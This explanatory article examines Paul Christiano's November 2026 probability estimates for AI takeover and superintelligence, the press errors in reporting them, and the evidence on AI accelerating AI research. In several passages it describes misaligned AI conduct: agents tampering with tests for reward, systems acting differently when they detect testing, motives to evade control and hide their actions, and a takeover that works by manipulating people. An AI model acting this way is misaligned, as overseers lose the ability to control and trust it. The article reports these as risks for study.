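# Paul Christiano's November 2026 probability estimates for AI takeover and superintelligence

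## What Christiano said in November 2026

In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 10% risk of an AI takeover within the next year, and a significantly higher risk if AI developers proceed at full speed. He saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, will exist within a year if development does not slow. He also called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and compared it to a coin flip if the industry moves as fast as it can.

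These forecasts cover different events and periods, and several are conditional. Some press reports conflated them almost immediately. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) changed the period of the coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so" and credited Christiano with a 20% estimate that, according to Gizmodo, came from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

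Christiano works on alignment, the branch of AI safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for producing such answers. He founded and still heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, as its technical director according to the organisers of his Toronto lectures and as its head according to the podcast host who interviewed him. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. It listed him as a current senior adviser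 at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across the whole organisation, and attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he gave his November estimates on the podcast as a private citizen and said he was not giving the board's views.

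### Where and when he said it

Christiano spoke first in Toronto, at the Hinton Lectures, a yearly public series hosted by the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's page *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists three evenings: Monday 9 November on alignment, Tuesday 10 November on staying in control of AI that improves itself, and Wednesday 11 November on governance. Christiano made his statements about three years, the coin flip and the coming six to 12 months on the Monday. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes that lecture at length. He told the audience he would begin with his most important sentence, which was the one about a high risk of takeover.

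Press reports are unreliable on these dates. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, put the opening lecture on the Tuesday. Wells gives Monday in the text and Tuesday in the subtitle. A photo caption in Gibbs's next report, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), has Christiano speaking on 11 October, a month before he arrived. The organiser's recordings are a better source. The start date matters because the forecast has a deadline, and three years from the opening lecture is 9 November 2029.

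*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a *Dwarkesh Podcast* interview, was published with a transcript on 16 November, a week after Toronto. The one-year figures come from its opening minutes. Christiano said that the danger had gone from something hypothetical to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Patel asked whether that meant a risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity, and Christiano said it did. Patel then asked where he would place the risk, and Christiano answered 10%, now counting over a full year. Patel was the one who introduced the word "takeover" in that exchange. Christiano accepted it without redefining it, a week after he had defined it on stage, so it is reasonable to apply the Toronto definition to the podcast figure.

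Late in the month, Christiano made his case again in a CNN interview with Anderson Cooper. *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026) retells the interview as a detective story, mostly in paraphrase. In that account, Cooper read the Toronto statements back to Christiano, who stood by them. The retelling is weak evidence of the exact wording, and the table below does not include the interview.

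| Christiano's words | Event | Time limit | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a high risk of an AI takeover" | AI takeover | "within the next 3 years", to November 2029 | None stated | Lecture of 9 November, in Wells |
| "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years, in Wells's paraphrase | Development "along the most rapid trajectory" | Lecture of 9 November, in Wells and Wilkins |
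| "meaningful risk" | AI takeover | "the next six to 12 months" | None stated | Lecture of 9 November, in Wells |
| "a pretty severe risk" | AI takeover | "the next 6-12 months" | None stated | Podcast of 16 November, Patel |
| "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | "over the next year", to November 2027 | None stated | Podcast of 16 November, Patel |
| "significantly more than a 10% risk" | AI takeover | The same year | Developers go "full speed ahead", without precautions that would significantly slow them | Podcast of 16 November, Patel |
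| "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence exists | "within one year", to November 2027 | "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow" | Podcast of 16 November, Patel |

The coin flip is the hardest estimate to interpret. In the fuller quotation that Wilkins prints, Christiano imagines the industry building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can", but he gives no date. The three-year limit comes from Wells, who reports that Christiano was trying to explain what a "high risk" within three years meant. That is the natural reading, since he had opened the lecture with the three-year period. The quoted words do not support a one-year limit.

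Listeners could attach very different probabilities to "high", "meaningful" and "severe". According to Wells, Christiano himself found it hard to say what a high risk was. He hoped the true figure was below 50%, because he hoped governments would slow AI development, but he added that even then "the risk remains exceptionally high". He was a little more definite about how the risk is spread over the three years, saying that there is "material risk in the immediate future" and that "much of the risk is further out".

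### What counts as a takeover

Christiano first defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. In that situation, he said, an ordinary person or Donald Trump would have as little hope of stopping the systems as one member of the audience would have of stopping the US military. The example of Trump implies that even his command of the military would not help him stop the systems.

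This definition is demanding and excludes much of what people fear from AI. An AI system that did enormous damage would not meet it if its developers could still switch the system off. On a plain reading, a coup in which a general or a company used obedient AI to seize power would not meet it either, since a human would be in control. Mass unemployment is also excluded. The risk of these outcomes is additional to Christiano's 10%.

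People could become unable to stop the systems without fighting and losing a battle. In Gibbs's report of the later lectures, Christiano described an AI system that recruits human allies or plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be sure what was going on. Ordinary people could not easily tell whether AI had caused a problem or a government or technology company had caused it by abusing AI.

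Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" during an AI takeover, or shortly afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable. But he allowed for a takeover that people survive, which he also called terrible because it would more or less end human self-determination. His 10% estimate is therefore for a takeover within a year, not for human extinction, and the deaths he described depend on a takeover that he thinks will probably not happen in that time. Wells's subtitle for the article, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than anything in the passages Wells quotes.

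The most repeated line of the week gives the subtitle some support. Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". He gave no percentage or deadline with it. He was comparing causes of death over the rest of the listeners' lives, and the most likely cause need not be more likely than all the others combined. Wilkins writes that this will happen "in a matter of months", but Christiano does not say that in the words Wilkins quotes.

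He speaks of an accident because nobody would have intended the result. The underlying fault is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) traces this gap to how developers train AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own. They use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The behaviour that scores well is usually the good work developers want, but sometimes it isn't. For example, an agent that earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests can earn it by writing a better program or by tampering with the tests.

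In a more capable agent, the same gap could create reasons to undermine human control, gather power and resources, and hide what it has done, because each would serve a goal that was correlated with reward in training. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. Testing may not reveal the gap, because a system that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

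In his September statement, Christiano wrote of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and did not use the word "takeover". Loss of control is the point at which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems, and a takeover is the situation in which those uncontrolled systems decide what happens. The words "catastrophic and irreversible" give the September phrase nearly the same meaning as "takeover", but comparing his September and November numbers still requires assuming that he meant the same event by both. Commentators also use the terms interchangeably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes the podcast's takeover figure as a risk of "loss of control".

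### Superintelligence and "overthrow the government"

On the podcast, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. By superintelligence he evidently meant AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. About a minute earlier, he had said there was a reasonable chance that developers would produce such systems within a year.

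The one-third figure is the probability that such systems will exist, not that they will do anything in particular. This is easy to miss because the figure is usually quoted with a more dramatic phrase. In the summary above the transcript, Patel writes that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of "superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year, and the episode's headline has a similar phrase. Christiano's own sentence refers only to "superintelligence".

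The phrase comes from Christiano. Mowshowitz quotes a separate passage from the podcast in which Christiano calls it "an urgent priority" to find out whether "AI that could overthrow the government" is three, six or 12 months away. Christiano gave no probability for any of those timeframes. Patel combined the number from one remark with the description from another.

Christiano describes superintelligence as a system that people have next to no chance of competing with or controlling. A government is unlikely to manage either, so such a system would be powerful enough to bring one down. But an AI system might be good enough at hacking, persuasion and planning to bring down a government while remaining worse than people at plenty of other work. That kind of system could arrive before superintelligence, so the chance of having one within a year could be higher than one in three. Christiano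 gave no figure for that chance.

Christiano put the chance of AI actually taking over within the year at 10%. Taking one in three as the chance that AI overthrows the government within a year would be a worse misreading. Patel did not write that, and neither of Christiano's remarks supports it.

### What kind of numbers these are

Christiano's figures are subjective probabilities. They express how strongly he expects each event and rest on his judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate how often civilisations lose control of superintelligence. In September, in a footnote to the statement, he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and wrote that such numbers express his beliefs and are not "a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

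Christiano's phrasing in November was even looser. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" implies that he considers 1% far too low, but it doesn't rule out 7% or 15%. Newspaper headlines that give "about 10%" are as exact as the remark allows. He also qualified the one-third and coin-flip estimates with "maybe" and "something like."

Christiano estimates that a year without an AI takeover is much more likely than a year with one, so if people are still in charge in November 2027, that alone will not show that he was wrong. He argues for acting on the figure because a takeover would be so bad. Similarly, few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, even though most such flights would land.

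The condition attached to a figure changes its meaning more than its imprecision does. A conditional estimate gives the probability of an event if something else is true. For example, a one in three chance of a flood if the flood barrier stays open is not the overall chance of a flood, which also depends on how likely the barrier is to stay open. An all-things-considered estimate already accounts for every possibility, including both an open and a closed barrier.

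Christiano's one-third estimate is conditional, since he said "if we do not slow". The coin flip and "significantly more than a 10% risk" are also conditional. He attached no condition to the 10% itself, and in the next sentence he contrasted it with what would happen if developers went full speed ahead. The 10% is therefore most likely an all-things-considered estimate that already includes some chance that developers slow down. This is a reasonable inference, but he did not use the label "all-things-considered" on the podcast, as he had for his September numbers.

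The conditions also differ from one another. The one-third estimate assumes that development continues on its current path. The coin-flip estimate assumes that the industry takes the quickest and easiest path it can find, which sounds more reckless than what companies do now. "Full speed ahead" without precautions that slow things down is somewhere near the coin-flip condition, but Christiano did not say that the two were the same. He also did not say how likely any of these paths is. He told Patel, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is "pretty likely we're going to need to" slow the process in some way, but this leaves open whether people will do so. If they do slow down during the coming year, the one-third estimate will no longer apply and its accuracy can't be tested.

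## The 20% figure wrongly attributed to Christiano

According to Gizmodo, Buck Shlegeris, not Christiano, estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI will stop people from living normally. Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026), published by Gizmodo on 12 November, attributes the quote to Shlegeris and links to his post on X.

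Shlegeris wrote of "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally". The reader might be "dead or enslaved", or affected by "collateral damage related to all this", such as released bioweapons or major wars.

The ID number of each post on X encodes when it was posted, and the number in Dellinger's link corresponds to the afternoon of 10 November, Toronto time. Shlegeris therefore posted the sentence in the week of the Toronto lectures, six days before the podcast came out.

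### How the sentence became Christiano's

Most of the Gizmodo article is about Christiano. Dellinger reports Christiano's coin-flip estimate, recalls his September numbers and then turns to other worried researchers, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Shlegeris comes next, in a paragraph that begins with his name and job.

Four days later, Wilkins cited the Gizmodo article in his report for Futurism. He put Shlegeris's sentence between two quotations from Christiano and added the words "Christiano continued". In Gizmodo, Christiano gives his coin-flip estimate and immediately adds that even with realistic policy responses "the risk remains exceptionally high". Futurism's version makes him seem to be describing the risk of being dead or enslaved within one year, when he was talking about a takeover within three.

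Wilkins also ended the quotation at "all this", omitting the mention of bioweapons and wars without marking the cut. His headline, in which an OpenAI board member warns the public that they could be "dead or enslaved" in a year, depends entirely on the words he took from Shlegeris.

Christiano might have said the same thing on stage, since Wilkins did not get all his material from Gizmodo. Wilkins links to the recording of the lecture, and his version of the coin-flip quotation is longer than Dellinger's. But his 20% sentence matches Shlegeris's for nearly 40 words, with only the punctuation and the percent sign changed, and two people are very unlikely to have come up with that wording independently. Gibbs, who covered the opening lecture for Newsweek on 11 November, reported no 20% estimate, although that article was short. When Patel asked Christiano on the podcast for the probability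 of takeover, he answered 10%.

The error reached Ukraine the next morning. 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* ("OpenAI board member assessed the risk of people dying because of AI within a year", 2026) relies on Futurism. Its author, Oleksandr Haidamashko, writes that Christiano "assessed the risk more concretely" and then gives the 20% figure. The site also has a Russian version.

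The description of the estimate became narrower as others repeated it. Shlegeris had counted death, enslavement and collateral damage, and gave examples of collateral damage. Wilkins dropped the examples. Haidamashko's article still mentions collateral victims, but the summary that 24 Канал supplies to search engines gives a 20% chance that people will die or end up enslaved. That forecast is more frightening than the original because it assigns the same probability to fewer outcomes. Shlegeris's own figure for death or enslavement alone can't be above 20%, and it is lower if he gave any weight to people surviving a war or an epidemic and remaining free.

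Futurism had still not corrected its article on 17 November. Wilkins uses the quotations to argue that Christiano undermines his position by staying at a leading AI company where he has decision-making power. Wilkins could have made the same complaint using Christiano's real estimates, which are alarming enough, but the false attribution also makes Christiano look inconsistent. The article came out on the same day as the podcast, so a reader of both would find Christiano giving 20% in one and 10% in the other, and might conclude that he had changed his mind or was hiding a view about disasters short of takeover.

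### What the 20% covers

The estimate is about effects on ordinary life, and Shlegeris's wording does not require people to have lost control. An AI takeover, in Christiano's sense, is about who is in charge. Suppose a misaligned AI system helps release a dangerous virus and its developers shut it down the next day. This would not be a takeover, because people would still be in control, but an epidemic could keep millions of them from living normally. A war that began because one country's AI system attacked another's power grid could also count toward the estimate.

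Misalignment still has to be the cause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes several overlapping kinds of AI disaster. In catastrophic misuse, people use AI to cause the harm, for example with biological weapons. In catastrophic misalignment and loss of control, AI disempowers people or causes them mass harm. Under these definitions, a terrorist attack using an obedient AI system is misuse and falls outside Shlegeris's 20%, even though he mentions bioweapons. A system that broke its developers' rules to help the terrorists would be harder to classify. Shlegeris may have meant to include some of these mixed cases, since his phrase "related to all this" is loose.

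He also wrote "you", which, read literally, makes this an estimate for the person reading the post. On that reading, the chance that misalignment causes such a disaster somewhere in the world would be at least 20%, because a war or an epidemic might ruin life on one continent and leave a reader on another fairly comfortable.

Dellinger's article includes no reasons for the figure. The sentence begins with "Overall," which suggests it summed up a longer argument.

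The timing suggests that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out on 5 November, prompted the 20% estimate, though this is only a guess. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic had given it unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts in response to the assessment. In the post that Dellinger quotes, Lifland was reacting to new research on AI accelerating its own development. Judging by the post numbers, he posted about two hours before Shlegeris.

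If Shlegeris based the estimate on METR's assessment, outsiders could not reconstruct it from that document. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is also about the speed of research. To estimate a probability of death, slavery or war from it, Shlegeris would have had to judge how capable the resulting systems would be, whether they would be misaligned, and how much damage they would do before anyone stopped them.

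### Why subtracting 10% from 20% does not work

Christiano's one-year estimate for takeover is 10%, and Shlegeris's one-year estimate for a wider set of disasters is 20%. Because the estimates come from different people, the difference between them isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of serious damage without a takeover. If one person had given both, that person's estimate of that chance would be roughly 10%.

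Call a takeover within the year T, and call it D if misalignment stops someone living normally within the same year. For any one person, the probabilities must satisfy:

P(D) = P(T) + P(D without T) − P(T without D)

The last term covers takeovers that leave daily life intact until the year is over. These are possible in principle, because AI systems could gain control some time before most people noticed any difference. Mowshowitz lists a point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of everyone as separate events with separate dates. But Christiano expects that a takeover would probably kill many people, either during it or soon afterwards. If nearly every takeover disrupts ordinary life before the year is out, the last term is close to zero. A consistent forecaster will then put D at least as high as T, and the gap between them is the risk of damage without a takeover.

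The equation needs a separate set of numbers for each man, and each has supplied only one number. Shlegeris's quoted sentence doesn't give a probability of takeover. His 20% leaves 15% for other damage if he puts takeover at 5%, but only 2% if he puts it at 18%. Christiano gave no figure for the wider event. His would have to be at least about 10%, but it could be 12%, or it could be 25%, which would make him more pessimistic than Shlegeris about the event Shlegeris was estimating.

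Dellinger's remark that Shlegeris "went further" does not establish that Shlegeris thinks a takeover is more likely than Christiano does. The remark comes straight after Lifland's worry that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. It may mean only that Shlegeris went further in describing what could happen to people, which he certainly did.

Both figures are also imprecise. If Christiano's 10% could mean anything from 7% to 15%, and "maybe 20%" anything from 15% to 25%, the difference could be anywhere from zero to 18 percentage points because of imprecision alone.

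### The coin flip that lost two years

The Futurism article also misstates an estimate that Christiano did give. Wilkins begins by writing that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", but Christiano's coin-flip estimate covered three years. In the Gizmodo article, Dellinger gives that period in the words "within the next three years", after the quotation from Christiano ends. Wilkins used a longer version of the quotation, which also names no period, and left out the three years.

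The change makes the forecast far more urgent than Christiano's, because he had told his audience that much of the three-year risk came later.

"The best odds we get" is also wrong because Christiano gave even odds only for the fastest path, which is close to the worst case. Dellinger reports him saying that companies like OpenAI would not build as fast as they can. Wilkins quotes the fastest-path condition two paragraphs later but does not mention the three-year limit anywhere in the article.

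Dellinger jokes that holding back would leave people with a dice roll instead of a coin flip. The dice roll's one-in-six chance is about 17%, but that number is part of the joke and Christiano did not give it.

Other outlets reported the time limit or the condition more accurately, but seldom both. Unlike Futurism, 24 Канал put the condition in its first sentence, but it gave no time limit. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gave the right time limit and explained that the 10% and the near-50% cover different lengths of time.

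| Report | Time limit on the coin flip | Condition on the coin flip | Who gets credit for the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellinger, 12 November | Three years | Labs build as quickly as they can, without intervention | Shlegeris |
| Wilkins, 16 November | "the next year or so" | Missing from the opening, quoted later | Christiano |
| 24 Канал, 17 November | None | AI develops along the fastest path | Christiano |
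| EconoTimes, 18 November | Three years | Labs "fail to take proactive steps" | Figure not mentioned |

The condition in EconoTimes is looser than Christiano's. A company could take no new precautions and still develop AI at less than full speed, for example because it lacked computing power or kept its existing safety checks. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if the company sets out to build as fast as possible, which, by Dellinger's account, Christiano did not expect.

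## One-third: superintelligence within a year

Christiano thinks superintelligence could exist by November 2027 because AI systems are taking over the work of building better AI systems. On the podcast he called this his main worry for the very short term. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he said automation leads to "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research.

### How AI research could feed on itself

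An AI researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains a small model with the change and studies the result. Most ideas fail, and the few that work go into the next large model.

AI systems can take over this work piece by piece, starting with the coding. Once they can do all of it, a company can get more research done without hiring anyone, by running thousands of copies day and night on chips it already owns. The quality of the research rises when the copies develop a successor with better ideas. If the successor also needs less computing power for the same work, the company can run more copies of it on the same chips and put them to work on the next model.

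An intelligence explosion is a fast version of this loop. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that it could follow once AI systems do all the work of AI research. Six months of it could then bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same computing power. Nine years of progress in six months would be about 18 times the average pace since 2017. Christiano believed the result would be superintelligence.

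He was much less sure that the explosion would happen. He called the existing evidence "very uncertain" and wrote only that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Returns diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each new one takes more work than the last, so AI researchers have to improve faster than the problems get harder.

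As a simple rule, progress speeds up if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research AI can do on the same chips. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down.

Suppose that AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, and that it needs six months to double the total. In a strong loop, this makes the software three times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the AI now works three times as fast, so it needs only four months. In a weak loop, the software becomes only one and a half times as efficient, and the next doubling takes eight months. The numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the two runs end up:

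| Doublings of total research | Strong loop: month reached | Strong loop: efficiency | Weak loop: month reached | Weak loop: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3× | 6 | 1.5× |
| 2 | 10 | 9× | 14 | 2.3× |
| 3 | 12.7 | 27× | 24.7 | 3.4× |
| 4 | 14.4 | 81× | 38.9 | 5.1× |

Both runs look similar in the first six months. If efficiency exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take six months. The strong loop would go through infinitely many doublings before month 18 in the model, so something outside it has to stop the loop.

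A shortage of computing power could stop it much earlier. Testing a new training method can occupy many chips for days or weeks, however clever the researcher who proposed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, four times the labour with the same chips produces only twice as much research.

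This is enough to reverse the strong loop in the example. Software that is three times as efficient would speed up research only about 1.7 times, the square root of three. The second doubling would take almost seven months instead of four, and the third would take eight. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research made the software more than four times as efficient.

Companies can loosen this limit by buying more chips. Better software also reduces the computing power some experiments need, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. Nobody knows how much these would help once AI did all the research, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about that question.

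### The burst of mathematics

Constantin reports that on the podcast, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

Later in November, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

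AI systems therefore already do original research in mathematics, a demanding field, and do a lot of it quickly. The many theorems they have proved are strong evidence that they can do more than recombine what people have written. The skills they use in mathematics also overlap with those needed for AI research, which involves a lot of mathematics and even more programming.

But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A system can try an argument, have a computer check it and try again, without training another model to find out whether the idea works. The results are good evidence about the quality and quantity of AI labour, but not about how much that labour will achieve when access to chips is limited.

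### What METR measured at Anthropic

Christiano also cited METR's finding on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is more directly relevant because it concerns AI development itself. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team saw staffing data, employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

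The main yardstick was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Lorica give these results:

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
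| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The lower figure for all developers is a reason to be cautious about that estimate. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

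The overall judgment also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that restriction in its opening claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Superintelligence in Christiano's sense would have to be better than people at almost everything, including work that is hard to score.

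A faster pace could have causes other than AI. A few years ago, developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that on three of its four measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore speed up progress for a while even if researchers work no faster.

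METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would be adding 80% of the old pace and other causes 20%. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the finding that matters most to Christiano's estimate, but readers have to take METR's word for it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop). METR reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible motive, particularly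 if one is worried about a race.

Other documents from the same investigation make the doubling easier to believe. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

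The finding surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A fortnight later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's tests of publicly available models and found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

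Even so, doubling the pace once falls far short of an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic kept going at twice the old pace, it would make two years' worth of progress in the next year. If the pace doubled again after six months, Anthropic would make three years' worth. Christiano's September scenario has nine years of algorithmic progress happening in half a year, so the pace would have to keep rising steeply.

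### How much faster the researchers are

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

Her argument has three steps. First, models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them, so if AI has doubled the overall pace only by improving software, software progress must be more than twice as fast as before. (If software had supplied half of earlier progress, for instance, it would have to go three times as fast to double the total.) She estimates that software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because METR's figures are uncertain.

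Second, researchers need experiments as well as time. In the model where labour and experiments count equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps growing. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, and stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

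She imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity and the match may be luck.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, had reached a more modest figure by a different method. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, but not that they were doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of their job. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before coding agents, which is doubtful when agents can write very long programs at almost no cost.

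Data from OpenAI point to a possible obstacle. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) cited a November report by OpenAI on its own researchers. The researchers' use of AI, measured by the amount of text the models processed, had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had barely grown. Grendel1209 argued that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should show a similar acceleration if AI had really doubled the pace at Anthropic.

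This is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments doesn't settle it. If OpenAI's chips are already busy, extra AI labour can't produce many more experiments, though it could still produce better ones. The flat line would then suggest that computing power is now the limit, and further speedup would depend on how much AI systems can learn from each experiment. In Cotra's half-and-half model, learning twice as much from each experiment would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips for experiments, making research about 1.4 times as fast.

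### How close full automation is

The work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up AI research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. In practice AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real speed-up can be larger. But most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which is why Christiano ties the explosion to full automation.

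In his September statement, Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. That period ends in March 2028 if counted from the day he cited it. He called his own forecast "extremely uncertain" and thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

His November estimate has an earlier deadline. For superintelligence to exist by mid-November 2027, full automation would have to come by about May if the explosion took six months, or by September if it took two. Both dates are well within OpenAI's 18 months and near the early end of Christiano's range.

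Simple projections differ on whether superintelligence would arrive within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's research data and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year, which would be slightly too late. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The feedback loop doesn't require full automation, so progress could already be very fast before Todd's projection reaches that point.

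One in three seems a reasonable estimate from such evidence. No formula produces it, and someone could estimate 15% or 50% from the same numbers. But an estimate of 1% would require confidence that the trend will soon break, and METR's findings give no grounds for that.

### Could a system trained in a data centre cope with the world?

The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics, programming and benchmarks. Patel and Christiano discussed whether AI systems that learn inside a data centre would be any good at tasks outside it.

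Robots are cheap to train in simulation, where they can fall over a million times without breaking, but what they learn there may not work on a real floor. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a robot from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality with no adjustments. Many other tasks don't transfer so well. Lee thinks a similar gap explains why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than law, architecture or sales.

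According to Patel's summary, Christiano answers that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Patel titles part of the discussion "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". On this view, a system does not need to practise every real task in advance if it can learn new ones quickly as they arise, much as a new lawyer learns on the job without having met the client or the judge before.

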